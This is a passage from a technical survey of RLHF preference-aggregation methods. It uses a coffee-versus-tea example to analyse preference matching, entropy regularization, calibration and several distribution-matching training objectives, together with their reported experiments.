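Several methods lose less information in fitting by learning more than one reward. For the three drinks, two rewards would be enough, one for the coffee drinkers with weight 0.6 and one for the tea drinkers with weight 0.4. Together they can reproduce all three win rates as closely as desired. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that looks for a small set of rewards with this property without first sorting annotators into groups.

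Chakraborty and colleagues sort annotators into groups. Their algorithm alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward that best explains their labels and refitting each reward to its group. It then trains one policy to maximize the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Suppose the only options are coffee and tea, and each group gives its favourite a reward of 1 and the other drink 0. The best policy then suggests each drink half the time, whether the population divides 60–40 or 90–10, so it is no longer one-sided but still doesn't match the preference split.

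Shirali and colleagues object that the max–min objective depends on the level of each group's rewards, which comparisons can't determine. Adding 1 to both of the tea drinkers' rewards leaves their predicted choices unchanged, but it makes the coffee drinkers the worst-off group under every policy, so the optimal policy switches from an even mixture to coffee every time. Max–min training therefore needs a convention for comparing rewards between groups. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards avoid this kind of problem, and they recommend the average.

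They also found a way to learn the average reward, in which someone from each group judges every pair and only the unanimous verdicts are kept. If coffee's reward exceeds tea's by 0 in one group and by 2 in the other, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors coffee are e² to one. The logarithm of those odds, divided by the number of groups, is 1, which is the average gap. On chatbot data with simulated preferences about length, this method raised the reward model's agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%. But it wastes a lot of data, because it discards every pair on which the groups disagree. They prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the right answer has to do the same.

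Personalized methods estimate a reward for each user. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) extracted many scoring directions from ordinary comparisons by analysing how preferred responses differed from rejected ones. A few comparisons from a new user then determine how to weight the directions. On a test of humour, the best direction scored the preferred response higher 96.4% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a single reward on the same small model. This probably overstates the advantage, because the researchers used the test results to pick the best of 100 directions. With a larger model, the figures were 95.2% and 89.3%.

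Another approach gives the reward model a variable that represents the user. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that when there is little data per user and the reward model is very flexible, one such method can end up ignoring this variable and using a single reward for everyone. The paper proposes a training method that reduces the problem.

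If the system knows who is asking, it can give coffee drinkers and tea drinkers different answers, and maximizing each person's reward need not exclude the minority. If it doesn't know, the developer still has to decide how to combine the rewards. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that more detailed preference data doesn't settle this question. If the system simply maximizes a weighted average of the rewards, it again gives everyone the same answer, except in a tie.

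## Preference matching: the regularizer that reproduces the split

A policy that maximizes reward can still give a single answer even when the rewards are learned better, so Xiao and colleagues (2024) changed the training objective. They looked for one whose best policy suggests coffee 60% of the time when 60% of people prefer it.

They call such a policy preference matching. A policy matches preferences with respect to a reward r if it gives every response y to a prompt x the probability

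π(y | x) = e^r(x,y) / Σ e^r(x,y′),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. This is the Plackett–Luce formula, applied to the policy instead of to people's choices, so a reward gap of 0.405 gives coffee 60% and tea 40%. The definition refers only to the reward, so a matching policy reproduces any errors in the reward along with the preferences.

Xiao and colleagues want preference matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. On a question with one right answer, a matching policy would reproduce the labelers' mistakes. Their objective treats both kinds of prompt alike, so a developer would have to separate them beforehand.

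### Deriving the regularizer

Start with the mean reward and add a bonus R that depends on how probable the policy makes each response. For one prompt with k possible responses, the objective is

Σ π_i (r_i + R(π_i)),

where π_i is the probability of response i and the probabilities add up to one. Setting R to zero gives pure reward maximization. The task is to find a function R for which the matching policy is optimal whatever the rewards happen to be.

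At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. Its derivative with respect to π_i must therefore be the same for every response:

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i R′(π_i) = constant.

Under a matching policy, r_i equals ln π_i plus ln Σ e^(r_j), and the second term is the same for every response. Substituting this for r_i gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + constant.

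Since R has to work for any set of rewards, π can take any value between 0 and 1. Differentiating both sides with respect to π then gives a differential equation:

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0.

The first two terms are the second derivative of πR, so (πR)″ = −1/π. Integrating twice and dividing by π leads to

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ can depend on the prompt, but neither changes the best policy. C₁ adds the same amount to the objective for every policy. The last term adds Σ π_i × C₂/π_i = kC₂, which is also the same for every policy. Only −ln π matters. (If a prompt had exactly two possible responses, other functions would work too, because the condition would link only pairs of probabilities that add up to one. A third response rules them out.)

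So far, this shows that no other bonus of this form can work in general. To show that −ln π does work, rewrite the objective in the same way as for the KL penalty:

E[r − ln π] = E[ln(e^r/π)] = ln Z − KL(π ‖ π_PM),

where Z is the sum of e^r over all responses and π_PM is the matching policy. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π_PM, under the same assumptions about the policy and the optimizer as before.

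The average of −ln π is the Shannon entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Preference matching is therefore reward maximization with an entropy bonus whose weight is exactly 1. For a policy that suggests coffee with probability p, the objective is

0.405p − p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Share of coffee | Mean reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.203 | 0.693 | 0.896 |
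| 60% | 0.243 | 0.673 | 0.916 |
| 90% | 0.365 | 0.325 | 0.690 |
| 100% | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |

The slope is 0.405 − ln[p/(1 − p)], which is zero when the odds of coffee are 1.5, or p = 60%. The same bonus would also reproduce a 51–49 or a 90–10 split.

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, uses this bonus with a weight that researchers tune for performance. Xiao and colleagues describe their version as free of tuning, which is true only if the rewards are on a log-odds scale. If a reward model doubled every gap between rewards, the weight would have to be 2.

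In the paper's second interpretation, the bonus protects against an adversary who sees the policy and then changes the rewards within a fixed budget. If the adversary cuts coffee's reward, a policy that always suggests coffee suffers the full loss, while a mixed policy loses less. For a certain budget, the matching policy has the best worst-case reward.

Xiao and colleagues then extend the theorem to preference models that replace the exponential with some other increasing function g, but this extension fails in general. If g(r) = r, the rewards are the strengths themselves, 3 for coffee and 2 for tea. Their formula gives the bonus R(π) = −π/2, and the objective becomes 3p + 2(1 − p) − p²/2 − (1 − p)²/2. It is highest at p = 1, so the model would always suggest coffee. Their proof assumes that r_i and g⁻¹(π_i) differ by the same constant for every response, which holds for the exponential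 but not for most other functions. Using ln g(r) as the reward and keeping the ordinary entropy bonus fixes the problem.

### Why the standard KL penalty does not qualify

The usual KL penalty amounts to a bonus of −β ln π(y | x) + β ln π_ref(y | x). This bonus depends on the response as well as its probability, so the first theorem does not cover it. A second theorem covers such bonuses. They must still have the form −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π, and only C₂ may differ between responses. The KL penalty has this form only if β is 1 and the reference policy makes every response equally likely. With other settings, it can match a particular split only by coincidence.

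Averaging the bonus over responses separates it into two parts:

β × entropy of π + β × E[ln π_ref(y | x)].

Standard training thus already includes an entropy bonus, but usually a weak one. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so with rewards on a log-odds scale, the entropy bonus is 10 to 100 times too small to match preferences. The second part rewards responses to which the reference policy gives high probability, which is how the reference policy influences the final split. Preference matching raises the weight of the entropy bonus to 1 and drops the second part. In theory, a model that starts by suggesting coffee 80% of the time then ends at 60%, which no KL coefficient could achieve.

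### Raw text and the conditional version

The reference term also keeps the model writing in ordinary language, and without it the method broke down. Xiao and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token of a response. A perplexity of 7 is roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, reached a perplexity of 2,343.56 after training with the exact matching objective, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

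A matching policy can put most of its probability on nonsense because there are so many possible texts. OPT's vocabulary has 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. The policy gives each sequence a weight of e^r, where r is its reward, however unnatural the sequence is. Suppose 10^30 of the sequences are sensible and their rewards all exceed that of the nonsense by the same amount. That amount would have to be about 147 for the sensible sequences to get even half of the total probability. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap that large means people would choose the nonsense about once in 10^64 comparisons. Reward models are trained on readable answers, which don't teach them to score nonsense that low.

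With Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose only from 5.48 to 7.15, but the damage was greater than this increase suggests. One sample response, about bird migration, kept repeating the same sentence, and another consisted of the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times. Repetition is easy to predict, so it keeps perplexity low. It also receives little entropy bonus, so the model was probably still far from the optimum of its objective.

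To fix this, the paper matches preferences only within a set M(x) of responses that make sense for the prompt. Inside the set, the bonus is still −ln π. Outside it, the bonus is −ln(π/ε), where ε is a small positive number. The optimal policy then weights each response inside the set by e^r and each response outside it by εe^r. As ε shrinks toward zero, so does the probability of a response outside the set, while the responses inside keep the right proportions to one another. This is true for any choice of M(x), so the theorem can't be used to choose the set.

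Xiao and colleagues include a response in the set if its probability under the reference policy is at least a threshold α. For all other responses, ε equals the reference probability. The method therefore matches preferences among responses that are plausible under the reference policy and applies the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 to the rest. Xiao and colleagues concede that this way of judging naturalness is somewhat arbitrary.

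The threshold can determine whether the method helps a minority answer. Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee 80% of the time and tea 20%, and people prefer coffee 60–40. With α = 0.1, both answers count as plausible and the trained model suggests coffee 60% of the time. With α = 0.3, tea falls below the threshold. Coffee then has a weight of 1.5 and tea a weight of 0.2, so the model suggests coffee 88% of the time, compared with 86% under standard RLHF with β = 1. The conditional version can therefore be slightly more one-sided than standard RLHF when the reference policy rarely suggests an answer that people like. If the reference policy never suggests tea, the trained model won't suggest it either.

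The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. These cannot sensibly apply to whole responses, because a typical 100-token response has a probability of around 10^−68. The threshold presumably applied to individual tokens. In that case, the optimal weight of a response is e^r multiplied by the reference probabilities of all its implausible tokens. This suppresses nonsense effectively, but the split between two sensible responses matches people's preferences exactly only if the products of those reference probabilities are equal, so the theorem about whole responses no longer guarantees an exact match.

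### What the 2024 experiments measured

Xiao and colleagues tested the conditional version on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B with a public dataset of about 112,000 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for the final reinforcement learning stage.

Their main measure is preference-matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and calculated the first one's share of the pair's combined probability under the policy. They compared this with the share the reward model predicts, using the KL divergence, and averaged the result over prompts. A divergence of zero is a perfect match. The table shows standard RLHF and the matched run with the lowest divergence at each β.

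| Model and β | Divergence, standard | Divergence, matched | Length, standard | Length, matched | Entropy, standard | Entropy, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 131 | 256 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 115 | 253 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B, 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 108 | 254 | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 110 | 229 | 1.85 | 1.71 |
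| OPT-1.3B, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 111 | 255 | 1.79 | 1.41 |
| OPT-1.3B, 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 89 | 241 | 1.84 | 1.57 |

All 18 matched runs, including those with other thresholds, had a lower divergence than standard RLHF at the same β. The 29% to 41% improvement reported in the abstract is based on the best result for each model, while the reductions across all six rows range from 13% to 41%. Perplexity rose slightly, for example from 4.82 to 5.64 for Llama-2-7B at β = 1.

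The paper later appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. In its announcement, the University of Pennsylvania describes the method as a way to align models with human preferences while preserving diverse feedback. The experiments did not test this directly, because the metric compares the policy with the reward model rather than with people's preferences. A policy that matched the reward model could score a perfect zero even if the reward model estimated every split in those preferences incorrectly.

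β makes the comparison with people even harder. In these experiments, Xiao and colleagues divided the learned reward by β and used the result as the reward to match. At β = 0.1, this makes every reward gap ten times larger, so a 60–40 split under the reward model becomes a target of 98.3–1.7. The largest improvement, OPT's fall from 1.16 to 0.68, brought the model closer to a target of this kind. Xiao and colleagues consider reward models typically overfitted, and calibrating an overfitted one would take a β above 1.

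The remaining divergences are also large. A policy that was certain about every pair would score 0.69 if the reward model rated every pair a tie. A policy that always gave the less popular answer to a 60–40 pair would score 0.92, the worst possible score for that pair. Llama's 1.57 is higher than either, so on many pairs the matched model must still have strongly favoured a response that the reward model gave a low probability.

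Some of the improvement may come from length, since differences in length can push the policy's shares towards 0 or 1. The matched models' responses averaged between 207 and 257 tokens, and many of the averages were close to 256, which suggests that many responses hit a limit on output length. If each model was tested on its own responses, the matched models' pairs would have been more equal in length, which would have brought the two responses' probabilities closer together even if the models had learned nothing more about preferences.

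The objective favors long output because each additional uncertain token increases −ln π. Equivalently, there are far more long texts than short ones, and each gets its own weight. The reference term in standard RLHF counteracts this, but the conditional version removes that term for plausible tokens.

The matched models' lower entropy is more surprising, since the method adds an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on fewer responses. But values near 1 for responses of more than 100 tokens only make sense as averages per token. Multiplying by length gives a whole-response entropy of about 113 for Llama's standard run at β = 1 and about 201 for the matched run. The matched model may therefore have been more varied over whole responses, though more predictable at each step. We can't tell from either number whether it recommended different things.

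### From preference collapse to overconfidence

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study by part of the same group, looked for the effects of preference collapse on questions with correct answers. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. If it gives its chosen answers a probability of 70%, then 70% of them should be correct. Pretrained models are usually well calibrated but become overconfident after training on preferences. According to the paper, this happens because a model that has learned to put nearly all its probability on one of two responses does the same with the options A, B, C and D, however likely it is to be right.

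The researchers fine-tuned four models already trained with RLHF or DPO on the correct answers to 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They compared this with temperature scaling, which divides all the model's log-odds by one constant. The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on held-out questions from the same datasets.

| Model | Before correction | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
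|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 19.5% | 11.3% | 2.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1% | 8.0% | 6.5% |

Accuracy also rose by one to four percentage points. On a separate dataset of science questions, fine-tuning still reduced the gap for all four models, although temperature scaling did better for Vicuna and about equally well for Llama.

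Temperature scaling can match preferences when the reference policy is even. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds of coffee are 1.5^10, and sampling at temperature 10 divides their logarithm by 10, which restores exactly 60–40. But a single temperature, like a single β, cannot undo a skewed reference policy.

The study did not use the matching regularizer, so its results do not test that method. They also do not establish that divided preferences caused the overconfidence, because any training that sharpens a model's probabilities could have the same effect. Calibration also differs from preference matching because it compares probabilities with the truth rather than with people's choices.

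When Xiao, Hou and colleagues trained a model only to reduce its calibration error, it drifted towards random guessing, with nearly perfect calibration but 25% accuracy. Similarly, a policy that exactly matches a poor reward can still give poor answers.

### When one answer has many phrasings

Up to this point, coffee and tea have each been a single response. Now suppose that the model can recommend coffee in nine ways and tea in only one. People judge the content and ignore the wording, so every coffee response beats the tea response 60–40 and has the same reward gap of 0.405. A matching policy gives each coffee response a weight of 1.5 and the tea response a weight of 1. The model then recommends coffee with probability

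9 × 1.5 / (9 × 1.5 + 1) = 13.5/14.5 = 93%.

If tea had the nine phrasings and coffee only one, the model would recommend coffee 14% of the time. The odds of recommending coffee equal the preference odds multiplied by the ratio of coffee phrasings to tea phrasings, so the method reproduces the split only if both answers have the same number of phrasings.

The 93% policy satisfies the definition of preference matching because the probabilities of any one coffee response and the tea response are in the ratio 60 to 40. Preference-matching divergence also compares two individual texts, so it would be zero. A model can therefore score perfectly on this metric and still hardly ever recommend what 40% of people prefer.

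The problem comes from Luce's assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. Economists call it the red bus–blue bus problem. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city paints half of its buses blue, the formula treats the two colours as separate options and predicts that the commuter will take a bus two times out of three.

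Treating every text as a separate option has the advantage of keeping variation in wording. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* gives the example of someone who doesn't care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts a nearly even split, and the paper argues that a language model should preserve this variation. Preference matching does so because it gives equally good wordings equal probability. But it also gives an opinion a larger total share when there are more synonyms for expressing it.

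The distortion in this example comes from adding up the probabilities of the nine texts. A better reward model would not help, because the reward is already correct. Procaccia and colleagues reweighted the comparisons so that near-duplicates no longer distort the fitted reward, but that would not remove the distortion here.

#### Matching answers instead of texts

To reproduce the 60–40 split, the policy has to match the total probability of each answer rather than the probability of each text. The entropy of a policy over texts is the entropy of the choice between coffee and tea plus the average entropy of the wording given that choice. The standard matching bonus includes both terms. Varied wording can add up to ln 9 = 2.20 for coffee and nothing for tea, so coffee's effective lead grows from 0.405 to 2.60, which corresponds to a 93% share. If the bonus covers only the choice of drink,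 coffee's optimal share is 60% again. A developer could then encourage varied wording separately, as long as the incentive does not favour the drink with more phrasings.

Weighting the texts gives the same result. If each coffee text has a weight of 1/9 and the tea text a weight of 1, and the policy makes each text's probability proportional to its weight times e^r, coffee again gets 60%. Standard RLHF has the same optimum when β = 1 and the reference policy recommends each drink half the time, spreading its coffee recommendations evenly over the nine phrasings. The similarity weights that Procaccia and colleagues use to fit rewards might be a starting point for choosing these weights, but the policy's objective would have to include them too.

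Any such method needs a rule for which texts count as the same answer. Suppose people like espresso and latte equally and prefer either to tea 60–40. If the two coffees count as one answer, the model recommends coffee 60% of the time. If they count as separate answers, espresso, latte and tea get weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and coffee's total rises to 75%. Both groupings are reasonable, and the pairwise comparisons can't settle which to use because they are the same in both cases. Asking people to choose from all three drinks at once would help by showing whether adding latte draws people away from tea or only from espresso.

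Many responses do not belong to a single group. An answer might recommend coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, or mention both and ask which the user prefers. When a survey question has fixed options, those options are the groups, and a developer can compare the model's total probability for each one with the share of people who chose it. For open-ended text, someone has to define the groups, and a different definition can change the shares as much as a different reward would.

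## Training objectives that aim at a chosen distribution

Preference matching is one of several attempts to give training a better target than the single highest-reward answer. Most of these methods have a best policy that can be written as a formula, so the simplest way to compare them is by what the trained model's answer probabilities are proportional to, which could be the reward, the exponential of the reward, or people's recorded answers. When 60% of people prefer coffee, some of these targets lead the model to choose coffee 60% of the time, some 50%, and some more than 99%.

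### In proportion to the reward

Under ordinary reward maximization, common answers get larger updates because each answer's probability multiplies its advantage. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing the reward of each outcome o by its current probability:

r̃(o) = r(o)/p(o).

The algorithm treats p(o) as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. They call the method inverse probability scaling. Writing R for the sum of all the rewards, the log-odds of outcome i over outcome j now change at the rate

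(r_i − r_j) − (p_i − p_j)R.

The second term lowers the probability of whichever outcome is ahead. Training settles where p_i = r_i/R, with R the sum of the rewards, so the model gives each outcome in proportion to its reward. If coffee has a reward of 3 and tea 2, and p is the probability of coffee, the rate is 1 − 5(2p − 1), which is zero at p = 60%.

The average scaled reward is the same for every policy that gives all outcomes some probability, because the p in the average cancels the p in the denominator. The updates instead follow the gradient of Σ r_i ln p_i. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, this sum is 0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p). It peaks when p is 60%, because it is the negative of the loss that developers use to fit a reward to a 60–40 split.

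The method needs rewards that are never negative and have a meaningful zero point, which comparisons don't provide. Rewards of 0.405 and 0 would give coffee every time. Adding 1 to both gives 58% coffee, and adding 10 gives 51%, although all three pairs fit the same comparisons. Using the strengths e^r as rewards solves this, because adding a constant to r multiplies every strength by the same factor, so the target stays at 60% coffee.

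An outcome can cover many texts, such as every way of recommending coffee, so the number of phrasings need not affect the split. Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. Ordinary GRPO ended up at the destination with 35 paths nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. With scaled rewards, the policy kept visiting both about equally often. It still settled on a few paths to each, so a language model trained this way might keep recommending both drinks but with less varied wording.

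They also trained a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles with several valid answers, all worth a reward of 1. The table shows the share of valid answers that turned up in samples from the trained models. (FlowRL is a flow-based method described below.)

| Puzzle | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
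| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These figures measure how many answers the model finds, not how often it gives each one. A test on another grid, with unequal rewards, more closely resembles the coffee and tea problem. In that test, the distance between the learned and target distributions fell from 0.028 under GRPO to 0.003. The improvement was smaller on a four-dimensional version, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

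In practice, the algorithm estimates p(o) from how often o appears in a group of samples, and divides by no less than a set minimum to keep updates stable. The best result on causal graphs came from groups of 16 and a minimum of 0.2. That minimum would be too high for a small minority. If preferences split 90–10 between coffee and tea, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, tea's scaled reward can't exceed 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, while coffee's is always at least 0.9, so training without a KL penalty would eliminate tea. A lower minimum avoids this but makes the updates noisier. Rare answers are also hard to sample. A model that suggests tea 1% of the time would produce no tea answer in 85% of groups of 16.

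Sinha and colleagues report large gains in designing drug molecules too, but their baseline, the standard method REINVENT, may have been unusually weak. On a task called ALL-AMIDE, it found only one molecule above a reward of 0.80 in 5,000 evaluations. GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task of the same name, and it needed about 1,400 evaluations to find 100.

### In proportion to the exponential of the reward

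Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are an older family of methods for sampling in proportion to reward. Researchers have used them to build objects such as molecules step by step. The process is like water entering at the start and dividing at each step according to the policy's probabilities. Training adjusts the policy until the amount of water reaching each finished object equals that object's reward.

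Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied this idea to language models that solve mathematics and programming problems. They set the amount that should reach each response to π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x,y)/β), where β corresponds to the KL coefficient. (Their own β is the inverse.) The training loss is then

(ln Z(x) + ln π(y | x) − ln π_ref(y | x) − r(x,y)/β)²,

where a small extra network learns Z(x), the total flow for the prompt. The loss is zero for every response only at the optimal policy of RLHF with a KL penalty. Zhu and colleagues present FlowRL as a shift from maximizing reward to matching a distribution, but at the same β both methods have this target. What differs is the loss that takes the policy there. They found that an inverse coefficient of 15 worked best, which corresponds to a β of about 0.067. With rewards on a log-odds scale and an even reference, the optimal policy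 would suggest coffee 99.8% of the time on the 60–40 prompt.

Two practical adjustments move FlowRL further from people's preferences. One divides each response's log-probability by its length, to keep long responses from destabilizing training. For two answers of 100 tokens each, this has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 100.

FlowRL also rescales the rewards in each group of sampled responses to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If half of a group suggests coffee and half tea, the rescaled rewards are 1 and −1 whether people prefer coffee 51–49 or 90–10. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a related method for image generation and robot control that normalizes both the target and the policy's probabilities within the group, which makes the effect of rescaling easy to calculate. With β = 1, the target for such a group is 88% coffee for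 either split. Rescaling makes training less sensitive to the units of the reward, but it also removes the original size of the reward gap, which reflects how divided people are.

FlowRL did well on the problems it was designed for. With a 32-billion-parameter model, it averaged 48.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. Its lead was smaller with a 7-billion-parameter model, where it averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.0% for PPO and 32.5% for GRPO. The smaller model also scored ten points lower with FlowRL than with GRPO on one benchmark, AMC 2023. A separate language model judged how varied the solutions were and gave FlowRL nearly twice PPO's score.

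Sinha and colleagues got a much less favourable result. On their grid, FlowRL concentrated on one of four equally rewarded regions, just as GRPO did. Some distance from their target is expected, because they wanted probabilities proportional to the reward, while FlowRL aims for probabilities proportional to an exponential of the reward. But equal rewards have equal exponentials, so the loss of the other three regions means that training also missed FlowRL's own target.

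The learned Z(x) may be one source of trouble. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with random noise in *GFlowRL*, average accuracy went from 35.6% to 36.2%. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, and adding the same number to the loss term for every response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to one. A poor estimate of Z(x) therefore adds noise to training without changing the target distribution. In the FlowRL training logs they examined, gradients exploded in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL instead estimates ln Z(x) by averaging over the sampled responses. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a rating of 2048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL.

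All of these language-model experiments reward correct solutions. Finding several routes to a correct answer doesn't show that a model would reproduce a division of opinion.

### Equal probability for every good answer

Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose for lost variety, aims to make all good answers equally likely. A developer chooses a reward threshold. Among the responses above it, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z, and replaces the reward of every other good response y with

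r(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].

The rarer a good response is under the reference policy, the larger its bonus. Substituting the modified reward into the formula for the RLHF optimum cancels the factor π_ref(y), so every good response gets the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). Responses below the threshold keep their ordinary weights.

If both answers to the drink prompt meet the threshold, the model suggests coffee 50% of the time, for any preference split and any reference policy that includes both drinks. If only coffee meets it, coffee is its own anchor and nothing changes, so the optimum at β = 0.1 is still 98.3% coffee with an even reference. No threshold gives 60% except by coincidence. The equality applies to individual texts, so nine coffee phrasings and one tea phrasing would give 90% coffee.

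When asked to pick 1 or 2 at random, many of the MARA runs gave both about equally often, while almost none of the ordinary runs did. The results for chat are more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on real user prompts. They counted a response as good if its reward fell in an upper percentile of those sampled. The table compares MARA with RLOO, the ordinary algorithm they based it on.

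| Measure | Starting model | RLOO | MARA, reverse KL | MARA, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward used in training | 10.94 | 15.56 | 15.42 | 15.33 |
| Reward from a different model | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| Distinct kinds of response | 4.01 | 3.88 | 4.14 | 4.62 |
| Semantic diversity | 0.220 | 0.192 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

MARA lowered reward only slightly and scored higher on a reward model not used in training. The forward KL version also produced more distinct kinds of response, an increase of about two standard errors. But semantic diversity, or how far apart the responses are in meaning, hardly changed and stayed below the starting model's.

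### Separate weights for variety and for the reference policy

The KL penalty rewards variety and closeness to the reference policy with a single weight. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell give each its own weight. Their method, soft preference learning, maximizes

E[r(x,y)] + αH(π) + βE[ln π_ref(y | x)],

where H(π) is the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is

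π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) exp(r(x,y)/α).

Setting α = β gives standard RLHF, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the entropy bonus of preference matching. Intermediate settings give policies that match preferences approximately while keeping some influence from the reference. Suppose the reference suggests coffee 80% of the time. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the final odds are 4^0.1 × 1.5 = 1.72, or 63% coffee, compared with 60% for odds of 1.5 alone. Standard RLHF at the same β would give 99.6%. The paper describes α = 1 as restoring proportional representation, but this is exact only if the reference is even or has no weight.

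The paper's example is a survey question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with four answers chosen by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If the reference model gives each answer equal probability and the reward fits these shares, standard RLHF at β = 0.1 raises each share to the tenth power and gives the leading answer more than 99.99% of the probability. Setting α = 0.5 only squares each share, which gives the leading answer 81%.

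The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole responses. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens the probabilities of each token separately, so small risks accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of being nonsense, 63% of 100-token responses contain at least one nonsensical token. Soft preference learning instead flattens the distribution over complete responses and leaves their ranking by probability unchanged.

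In tests with Mistral-7B, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a higher sampling temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. It beat every sampling method tested on six of the nine. Variety also helped with difficult mathematics when the model had many attempts. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions, soft preference learning needed 84 attempts to match what standard DPO achieved in 128. Standard DPO was best on easy and medium problems, where it helps to concentrate on the most likely solution.

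With β fixed at 0.1, the researchers raised α as high as 1.1. Quality declined, but the output never became mostly nonsense, unlike that of OPT-1.3B when Xiao and colleagues trained it on the exact matching objective. One likely reason is that soft preference learning used a DPO-style loss on readable responses from a dataset, so the entropy bonus was unlikely to push the model towards the vast number of meaningless texts.

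The best results came from values of α between standard training and full proportionality. The paper suggests that label noise may partly explain this. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset, and if much of that disagreement was random error, exaggerating the majority somewhat would correct for it. In that case α would be a crude noise filter, because it would apply equally to prompts where the disagreement is real.

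### A target written down in advance

A developer who knows the desired proportions can specify them without a reward, as Khalifa and colleagues proposed for language models in 2021. The developer states a requirement, such as that half of the generated biographies should be about women. The training target is the distribution that meets this requirement with the least change from the original model.

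For the drink prompt, let φ(y) be 1 if a response suggests coffee and 0 otherwise. The closest distribution has the form

p(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(λφ(y)),

where λ is the number that makes coffee's total come out right. If the reference suggests coffee 80% of the time and the target is 60%, every coffee text becomes 0.75 times as likely and every tea text twice as likely. Within each drink, the phrasings keep their relative probabilities. This avoids both the influence of a skewed reference on the split and the problem of unequal numbers of phrasings, without encouraging nonsense. In return, the developer has to know the right share for every kind of prompt and have a classifier that recognizes coffee answers.

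Training then moves the policy towards the target p. Later work, including a 2023 paper by Go and colleagues, extended the measure of distance between policy and target from KL to other f-divergences. All of them are zero when the policy equals the target, so the choice matters only when the policy does not fully match it. When an f-divergence is instead used as a penalty alongside a reward, the choice changes the optimum itself. *The Choice of Divergence* takes the penalty approach, using samples from the initial policy to help the model retain solutions it could already produce.

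### Learning from proportions

Other methods put the proportions into the training data. The simplest uses soft preference labels (unrelated to soft preference learning). The label for a pair gives the probability that coffee won, such as 0.6, rather than just the winner. DPO can use this label directly, with the same effect as training on every verdict separately. Soft labels therefore prevent the exaggeration caused by merging verdicts by majority vote, but the optimal policy is still the same as in RLHF, which chooses coffee 98.3% of the time from an even reference with β = 0.1.

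#### How identity preference optimization limits extreme rewards

When all the judgments on a pair agree, as they must if there is only one, no finite reward gap minimizes the logistic loss. The KL penalty then cannot restrain the policy, whatever its coefficient. Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. IPO avoids this problem by using the win probability instead of its log-odds.

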